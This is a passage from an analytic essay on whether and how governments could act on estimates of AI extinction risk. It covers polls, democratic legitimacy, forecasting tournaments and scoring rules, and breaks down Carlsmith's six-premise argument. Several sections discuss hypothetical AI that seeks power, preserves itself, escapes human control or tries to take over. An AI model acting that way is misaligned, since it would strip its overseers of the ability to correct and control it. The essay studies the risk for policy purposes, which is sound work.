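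The public seems to like the idea. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 5% figure doesn't show this, since a person can want both more regulation and an American victory in the race. In a later poll reported by *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% supported a prohibition under the statement's terms and 9% opposed it.

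Campaigners published both polls, and people who support a ban on superintelligence may not accept everything needed to enforce it. Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement to show what the ban might involve in practice. A Denier who thinks superintelligence is centuries away might sign the statement but object to a limit on training models that are no larger than some already in use.

### Does extinction risk count against democracy?

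Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that Rawls's own theory gives a reason to doubt that justice requires democracy. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who they would be in it or which generation they would belong to. He thought they would choose, among other things, an equal right to vote. Porter and Gibbons reason as follows:

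1. These people must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.
2. No generation would want earlier ones to have followed principles that endangered its existence, so the choosers would care a great deal about reducing existential risk.
3. Democracies are bad at dealing with distant, unlikely and complicated dangers. Voters have little incentive to inform themselves or correct their biases, and politicians think about the next election.
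4. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always minimises existential risk.
5. So the choosers have a reason not to require democracy, and to let societies experiment with alternatives.

The alternatives might give more power to well-informed citizens or choose legislators by lot. They would have to protect freedom of conscience and the other liberties on Rawls's list, which rules out ordinary dictatorships. Porter and Gibbons compare the choice to betting on several horse races without having seen most of the horses. The bettor has seen a colt with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in a worse state, but it would be odd to bet on the colt in every race.

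They don't claim to know that any other system would do better, and they think existential risk gives a significant but not necessarily decisive reason against requiring democracy. In particular, they set aside Rawls's argument that equal political rights support citizens' self-respect. They also don't rely on a p(doom). They accept that people dispute whether AI with the wrong goals is an existential risk at all, and they rest their case on less controversial dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war. The argument therefore gives no special reason to take decisions about AI away from voters.

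An obvious reply is that democracies are richer than other countries and less prone to famine. Porter and Gibbons answer that the cause may be liberal institutions rather than elections, and that the best system may be one nobody has tried. That is possible, but the non-democracies tried so far have also performed poorly. Another reply is that democracies could reform themselves, for instance by appointing an ombudsman for future generations. Porter and Gibbons doubt that this would help enough, since voters would still be ignorant and irrational.

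A stronger reply is that the experiments would produce only indirect results, since nobody can compare political systems by counting the extinctions they prevent, as Porter and Gibbons accept. Experiments with unequal political power may also be hard to end, because the people who gained power might refuse to give it up. Porter and Gibbons count permanent, universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, so a failed experiment could contribute to the kind of disaster it was supposed to prevent.

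Giving more power to informed citizens would also revive the dispute about experts. Someone would have to decide whether an estimate of 0.38% showed knowledge or ignorance, and the Deniers would not accept a test that they failed. It is also unclear whether voters are the short-sighted ones, since most Americans in the two polls favoured a prohibition that Congress has not passed.

### When success leaves no proof

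Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, raises a problem for any government, democratic or not, that acts on a forecast. Older theories of emergency power allow drastic measures against a danger that is already present, on the assumption that people will approve of them afterwards, having seen the danger for themselves. But if a government acts early enough to prevent a disaster, nobody sees the emergency that was supposed to justify its actions.

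People could learn little from the outcome about which group was right. On the earlier figures, if a halt removes 60% of the risk, the Affirmers put the probability that humanity survives at 98.8% and the Deniers put it at 99.8%. If humanity does survive, neither group has much reason to change its mind, because both expected it. Survival without a halt would also be only weak evidence for the Deniers' view, since the Affirmers would have given it a 97% chance.

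Governments faced a milder form of this problem with AIDS. *Democratic Alarmism* cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens's account of how rich countries contained the disease partly through frightening public campaigns. Because the campaigns worked, people later accused governments of scaremongering. Governments could point to places where AIDS was still spreading, but after a halt to AI development they would have no comparable case to show what would have happened without it.

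A dishonest government could exploit this by inventing a danger to gain power, then claiming that its measures had worked. The absence of a disaster would not disprove the claim. Consent beforehand therefore matters more than approval afterwards, which is a weak safeguard. Slate looks to the Talmud's discussion of how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe for a theory of how governments can legitimately act on foresight.

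*Democratic Alarmism* makes a more practical proposal, that citizens' assemblies agree in advance on when leaders may exaggerate a threat. Exaggeration would be a terrible idea for AI, where people already suspect that the estimates are inflated, but assemblies or legislatures could consent in advance to a halt and vote every few years on whether to renew it. Each vote would have to consider what researchers had learned about controlling AI, because both sides would have expected everyone to survive the halt, and survival would therefore not show which side was right.

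## How well AI forecasters have done, and what can be tested

An official deciding whose p(doom) to trust could look at each forecaster's other predictions. People who estimate the risk of extinction often also make forecasts about the next few years, such as how AI will do on a mathematics exam, and many of those have now come true or failed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament examined whether people who do well on such short-range questions tend to hold a particular view of the long-range ones.

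### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI or other threats such as nuclear war. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians for extinction from any cause of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The gap was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war, but people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear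 weapons. Knowledge of AI would not raise anyone's estimate for pandemics, so a general sense of how dangerous the world is probably explains part of the disagreement. Commenters on the announcement say that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup. The 3% may therefore depend a good deal on who signed up and who stayed.

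Hardly any participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing clues about the future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. People can do that more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. In support of this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

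Some participants instead blame the format for the failure to agree. One recalls working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. If the format hindered discussion that much, the failure to agree is weaker evidence that there was nothing to learn.

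Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers, which the organisers rewarded on questions about 2100, gave lower estimates of every risk. This could be a sign that the lower estimates are better, or these participants may just have held views close to the median. People often assume that others think as they do, which lets anyone whose own view is near the median predict it well without special insight.

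### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three of these are the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

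| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On each of the four measures, the experts gave the actual result a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models probably explain all four, so the evidence is much weaker, perhaps little stronger than a single result would provide.

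Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their AI forecasts may have been better because they knew more about AI, or simply because they were optimistic about technology.

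Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that anyone who trusts the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because experts in a field usually forecast worse than trained forecasters. The later results don't support this preference, especially for AI.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that predicts no change would be right every year until a disaster, so its success is no reason to think extinction is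 unlikely.

Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risk. This is the most important result for policy, because it means an official can't use the short-range scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%. With only 38 questions, the study could have missed a modest correlation, and the institute will check again when more questions resolve in 2030. One of those questions is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a human in all areas, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

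### Forecasts made since the tournament

The tendency to underestimate AI has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Someone who expected anything a company head promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

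Many of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks the same people about AI. Most participants expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed another set of forecasts, which 421 people made for the end of 2025 in an AI Digest survey. The table combines some of the survey's median forecasts with some that Todd reports. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Cybench is a set of professional hacking tasks. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

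| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest survey | Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
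| Todd | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

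Other forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculate that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Their record is still one of the better ones, since forecasters who expected progress to take decades were off by much more.

AI improved faster from 2024 onwards, and Todd explains that many of his own forecasts fell about halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. Anyone who forecast the same way would have been wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue all at once, so these results are not separate evidence that forecasters are too cautious. If progress had slowed instead, the same people would have looked too optimistic on every question.

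Expert opinion can also change quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy felt they were transforming the profession. Wiblin had meanwhile prepared a video on why experts expected AGI later than they used to, but the mood had reversed by the time it came out. A government that based a permanent rule on expert opinion in either month would have struggled to justify it.

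Three-quarters of the AI Digest's forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Their benchmark forecasts were mostly good, so a high p(doom) evidently doesn't prevent people from forecasting AI sensibly. But participants who expected such AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, and the forecasters as a group were less reliable about AI's effects on the world than about its benchmark scores.

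### Surveys of researchers

Before AI forecasters had much of a track record, people who wanted an expert estimate usually quoted surveys by the research group AI Impacts. For the 2023 survey, the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, according to its *FAQ*. In one question, the group asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

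The mean is so much higher because some researchers gave very large estimates. Under a cost-benefit test with a threshold of 10%, a policy would pass if officials used the mean but not if they used the median. The question also covers outcomes other than extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents had these in mind. Reporting the answer as a 5% risk of extinction is therefore misleading.

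AI Impacts asked different people slightly different questions to see whether the wording mattered. The median answer to the general question was 5%. One narrower version covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, and another covered only the next 100 years. Neither narrower event can be more likely than the general one, but one of the two versions got a median of 10%. Each respondent answered only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that the medians are rough.

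Researchers' answers about timing changed a lot from one survey to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the survey a year later.

Critics of the survey usually object that 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer, and that those who did may have been unusually worried. The first survey, in 2016, had a slightly higher response rate of 21%, and the researchers compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they could rule out a large bias from the characteristics they measured, but not from others.

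Self-selection can matter. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%, although the wording differed and the event took place more than two years after the survey. But AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that self-selection skewed its own survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of extinction.

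This reply answers one criticism of the survey but raises another. If people who barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the 5% probably reflects little expert knowledge of the danger. It may be closer to what an educated person would guess about anything alarming and uncertain. AI Impacts doubts that respondents meant some tiny probability, since someone rounding 0.0001% to a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

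Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore the survey's averages. AI Impacts answers that every policy relies on somebody's guess about the future, and that the survey at least disproved the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. But it also describes the figures as rough estimates, more a reason for further analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. The two sides therefore nearly agree on whether the survey could justify a restriction.

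### Can a track record reveal exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more generally against relying on track records, because ordinary scores can't identify people who exaggerate small risks. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Under the logarithmic score, forecasters get the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

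Suppose the true probability of an event is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%. The event almost certainly won't happen, and if it doesn't, the forecaster will lose only about 0.01 points under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score, even though the estimate was 10,000 times too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from a thought experiment that systematic exaggeration of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Forecaster F always knows the true probability. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives an estimate below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to answer around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of getting the better score.

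To check this, let *ε* be G's minimum of 0.01. The forecasters differ only when the true probability *p* is below *ε*. On such a question, F's expected lead under the logarithmic score is

*p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*)).

This averages about *ε*/4 over all values of *p* from 0 to *ε*. Only a fraction *ε* of the questions fall in that range, so F's average lead over the whole set is about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025 points per question.

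Luck easily hides such a small lead. A single logarithmic score has a variance of about 0.25, and because F and G answer different questions, the variances add up. After *N* questions each, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of √(0.5/*N*). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

*N* = 1.645² × 0.5 / (*ε*²/4)² ≈ 2 billion.

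Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million is 1/*ε*⁴, which keeps only the power of *ε* and ignores constant factors. For the Brier score they use 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion, while the full calculation gives about 2 trillion. Their conclusion follows from their assumptions, and the exact figures are larger.

But the assumptions are doing most of the work. In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions. F and G then get identical scores whenever they agree, and luck on those questions no longer matters. Suppose the organisers also choose only questions with true probabilities below 1%. F's average lead per question is then *ε*/4, and the variance of the difference between the two scores is also about *ε*/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when

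*N* × *ε*/4 = 1.645 × √(*N* × *ε*/4),

which means *N* = 1.645² × 4/*ε*, or about 1,100. This uses a normal approximation, which is slightly too generous to F because only a few of the events will happen. A more exact calculation gives about 1,400. The table shows how the requirement changes with the choice of questions.

| Questions | Needed under the logarithmic score | Needed under the Brier score |
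| --- | --- | --- |
| Different for each forecaster, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same for both, all probabilities | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| The same for both, all below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

Testing someone's small probabilities doesn't require a perfect forecaster for comparison. If someone correctly gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each, the probability that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none would be evidence that the estimates were too high. The same test needs about 100 events rated at 3%, or nearly 800 rated at 0.38%.

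A test could therefore detect exaggeration of tail risks, but it would have to be designed for the purpose. Organisers could ask forecasters how likely each of many small banks is to fail this year, or how likely each of many stable governments is to fall in a coup. The events would have to be close to independent, since one financial crisis could bring down 50 banks at once. Few forecasters have taken a test like this, and 38 questions on mixed subjects are not nearly enough. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is working on ways to improve forecasts of low probabilities.

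Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They think a forecaster with only a rough idea of a risk should therefore report the higher end of the range, though they explain in a footnote that the best answer is the mean of the range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 2% should say 1%.

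An official doing a cost-benefit calculation needs the mean, because expected deaths depend on it. The scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean, so it elicits the right number here, provided the forecaster has good reason to take the 2% seriously. That number may still sound too high to a person torn between "negligible" and "small".

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might be able to take tests that would exhaust a human panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a benchmark of real questions about the future. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

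Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series, such as share prices, where looking up past frequencies helps a lot. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events that require more judgement. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these too, the first time a named AI system had done so. The comparison is weakened by the age of the human data. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round for the autumn of 2026.

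An AI forecaster could easily answer 1,400 questions about rare events, though people would still have to wait for the outcomes. A government could then know whether the forecaster tends to overestimate small probabilities, which it can't know about most of the people it now hears from.

This would not make an AI system's estimate of p(doom) independent. AI models learn from human writing, including published estimates of extinction risk and the arguments for them, so a model's estimate that is close to the experts' 3% may just repeat theirs. Google DeepMind and xAI built two of the systems that matched the superforecasters, and an official who relied on those would be using a company's product to decide whether to restrict that company.

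### What a record cannot settle

A forecaster could pass the rare-event test perfectly by looking up how often banks fail and coups succeed, as an insurer would. That method doesn't work for extinction from AI, which has no comparable past cases. Failing the test would be more informative, because someone who struggles to go below 1% for a bank failure probably has the same difficulty with extinction. An official would then have a reason to trust their p(doom) less. Passing would remove that reason for doubt, but it wouldn't show that the estimate was right.

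It is also unclear whether people who underestimated what AI could do have underestimated how dangerous it is. They may have, because if powerful AI is coming sooner than they thought, there is less time to prepare and more time before 2100 for something to go wrong. But the forecasting record is mainly evidence about how soon such AI will arrive, and a p(doom) also depends on what the AI will do once it exists.

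Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by assuming a 20% chance that AI powerful enough to kill everyone would arrive by 2100. If they became certain that it would arrive and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise fivefold to 1.9%, still below the AI experts' median. To reach 10%, they would also have to become much more pessimistic about whether people could control it, which mathematics scores don't measure. They might even become more optimistic if they had expected AI with today's abilities to do more harm than it has.

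One question in the AI Digest survey was more directly about danger. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give much help to people without expert training, and Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biologists made a similar mistake. This is some evidence that forecasters can underestimate AI's dangers as well as its abilities. But it concerns help for a human attacker, and officials can't use it to estimate how likely people are to lose control of an AI that nobody has built.

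## What an adequate explanation of a risk estimate contains

If track records can't show whose p(doom) to trust, an official has to judge the explanation behind each estimate. A bare number can lead an official to someone who has reasons, as Alexander argues, and the 2022 tournament published its participants' reasons. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who demand an explanation, don't say what a good one would contain.

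### Three things besides the probability

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem, because they often have to give a president a probability that nobody can look up. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), argue that a decision maker needs three more pieces of information:

- how reliable the evidence is, which they measure by how much the judgement still depends on what the analyst believed before studying the case;
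- how wide the range of reasonable opinion is;
- how far the estimate might move if people went on studying the question with the time and money they have.

Suppose an official receives two forecasts, one giving a 5% chance that a river will flood a city this winter and the other a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The entries below are invented.

| | Flood | Extinction from AI |
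| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 120 years of river levels | arguments, and experiments on weaker systems |
| Range of reasonable opinion | 4% to 6% | 0.3% to 20% |
| Where the estimate might be in two years | still about 5% | anywhere from 1% to 15% |

The official can decide about flood defences now, because waiting would add little information. Research could do more to improve the AI forecast, and a developer has more grounds to dispute it.

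The range of opinion is probably the hardest part of the explanation to report honestly. titotal cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. That range is too wide to be useful, so a forecaster has to say which answers are reasonable and why.

Weak evidence is a reason to wait only if more study could strengthen it, which is doubtful for a forecast of war. Finding stronger evidence seemed possible in 2007. American analysts were almost certain that Syria was building a reactor for a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme. President Bush decided not to bomb the reactor. It was years away from producing material for a bomb, so the analysts had time to keep looking.

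In 2011 President Obama ordered a raid on a compound in Pakistan although it was uncertain that Osama bin Laden was living there. Friedman told WUSF (2014), a Florida radio station, that advisers could have explained the uncertainty to Obama most clearly by saying that the chance was 65%, that personal estimates ranged from 40% to 95%, and that after nine months of surveillance and about 40 reviews the figure was unlikely to improve. Waiting would have given bin Laden time to leave.

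Officials seem able to use this information. Friedman and Zeckhauser presented three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a building where hostages might be, to 223 students at the National War College, most of them American military officers. They varied the probability of success and, separately, what analysts reported about the evidence, their disagreements and the prospects of learning more. All of these affected the students' answers. On a seven-point scale, support for waiting averaged 5.3 when the analysts disagreed and thought they might change their assessment, and 4.3 when neither was true.

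In standard decision theory, a 5% chance counts the same however good the evidence is. Friedman and Zeckhauser think reliability matters ethically, because many people believe a government shouldn't harm anyone without concrete justification. Their view is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but it treats reliability as a matter of degree.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is still the fullest published explanation of an AI risk estimate. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely it was that by 2070 people would permanently lose power to AI systems they could not control. People might survive this, so the estimate is not a probability of extinction.

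The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that can plan and understand what it would gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
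| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

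Because the probabilities multiply, halving any of them halves the total. Suppose a sceptic and a believer accept all of Carlsmith's figures except those for premises 3 and 5. The sceptic gives each of these premises 10% and gets a total of 0.3%. The believer gives each 80% and gets 21%, 64 times as high. They can stop arguing about how soon powerful AI will arrive and discuss whether people could make it safe, and whether people could stop it after a trillion-dollar disaster.

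By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, found no revised figures for the premises. Faster AI progress can't explain the whole change, because even someone who was certain of the first two premises and left the other figures unchanged would get only 9.9%. Carlsmith had presumably also become more pessimistic about a later premise, or about dangers the premises don't cover, but a reader can't tell which. The 5% estimate was therefore explained much better than the later one.

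### Objections to multiplying

People hesitate to call anything 95% certain, so adding steps to an argument tends to lower the final estimate. Someone who gives every step 80% gets 26% from six steps and 7% from twelve. Splitting a step in two shouldn't change the estimate, but to keep it the same, the forecaster would have to give each half about 89%. Carlsmith acknowledged this danger, and also that it is hard to properly imagine the earlier premises having come true. A person who really pictured AI doing a trillion dollars of damage might give premise 5 more than 40%.

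Carlsmith checked the estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the original premises.

A chain of premises also omits some routes to disaster. Someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He did not count disasters in which people misuse AI that does what they want. The 5% is therefore too low as an estimate of all existential risk from AI, even if every figure in the chain is right.

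Each figure is still a judgement. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on Carlsmith's mood. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that six guesses are no better founded than one. But a sceptic can look for the weak step in the reasoning, as with Silver's forecast about Trump.

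Breaking a risk estimate into steps explains it only if the forecaster calculated the total from those steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four factors, but chooses their values to match figures that well-known experts had already given. The paper openly presents these values as rough guesses. A forecaster who did the same without saying so could make any number look like the result of careful reasoning.

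A final adjustment can also matter more than the chain itself. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* describes an estimate built from 11 claims, which together gave about 37.5%. The blogger who made the estimate thought this was far too high and cut it to 3.38% to allow for bias and for factors the model had missed, which divided the odds of doom by about 17. An official would need an explanation of this cut more than of any of the 11 claims.

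### When an average misleads

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate probabilities for steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers and repeat this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates's best estimate, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the results.

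A smaller example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step we think the right probability is equally likely to be 90% or 1%. The four possible combinations are equally likely and give risks of 81%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.01%. Three of the four risks are below 1% because one low probability is enough to make the product low. The ordinary average is still about 21%, while the geometric mean is 0.9%.

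An official who hears "21%" might wrongly think the danger is moderate, when it is probably either tiny or enormous. Bates concludes that it is worth spending much more to find out which. The most informative question in the survey was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

But a cost-benefit calculation should use the ordinary average, not 1.6%. Uncertainty about independent steps doesn't change that average. In the small example it is 21% whether we multiply the averages or average the products. Bates's method changes our picture of the risk but doesn't reduce the expected harm.

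The method also combines one person's answer to one question with another person's answer to the next. Bates accepts that the method fails if the steps are related. If both steps in the example are always high or always low together, the average risk rises to about 41%.

### Where experts part

An explanation of a risk estimate can help people settle their differences only if it covers the points that divide them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, on nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that we can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other saw future AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself and gain control. Even so, 77% of all the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

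Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. About 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like self-preservation. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

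This could easily work the other way round, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about technology, and found no clear effect on their opinions. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) had several language models extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, including premises the guests had left unstated. They then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the points where the two arguments diverged. On average, 40% of these points were about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned present or past facts, and 11% concerned values.

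Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether good AI systems could limit the damage from bad ones. These questions are close to Carlsmith's premises 3 and 5.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts. A language model extracting their arguments may also add a premise the speaker never held, but two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. If the result is right, a government that published a long list of facts about current AI systems would leave most of the dispute unaddressed. A sceptic would want to know how the government thinks those facts lead to a catastrophe.

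### Stories and underwriters

One way to spell out those causes is to write them as a story. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The teams would repeat the process, and officials would combine the results. The paper divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each round should move some from the last group into the second.

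They model this on an exercise that the US government's terrorism insurance programme gave to insurers. In the exercise, a car bomb goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning and spreads radioactive caesium in a wind of 5 to 10 miles an hour. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

The exercise is a better precedent for estimating damage than for estimating probability. In the passage Carpenter and colleagues quote, insurers are asked what the bomb would cost them, not how likely it is. Insurers also know a lot about explosions and contaminated buildings, but they have no claims experience with AI takeover. Still, anyone writing a detailed story has to explain who could have intervened and why they failed, and a sceptic can object to a particular sentence. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain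 alarm as well as complacency, because some frightening ideas look implausible once someone has to fill in the details.

### With the measure and without it

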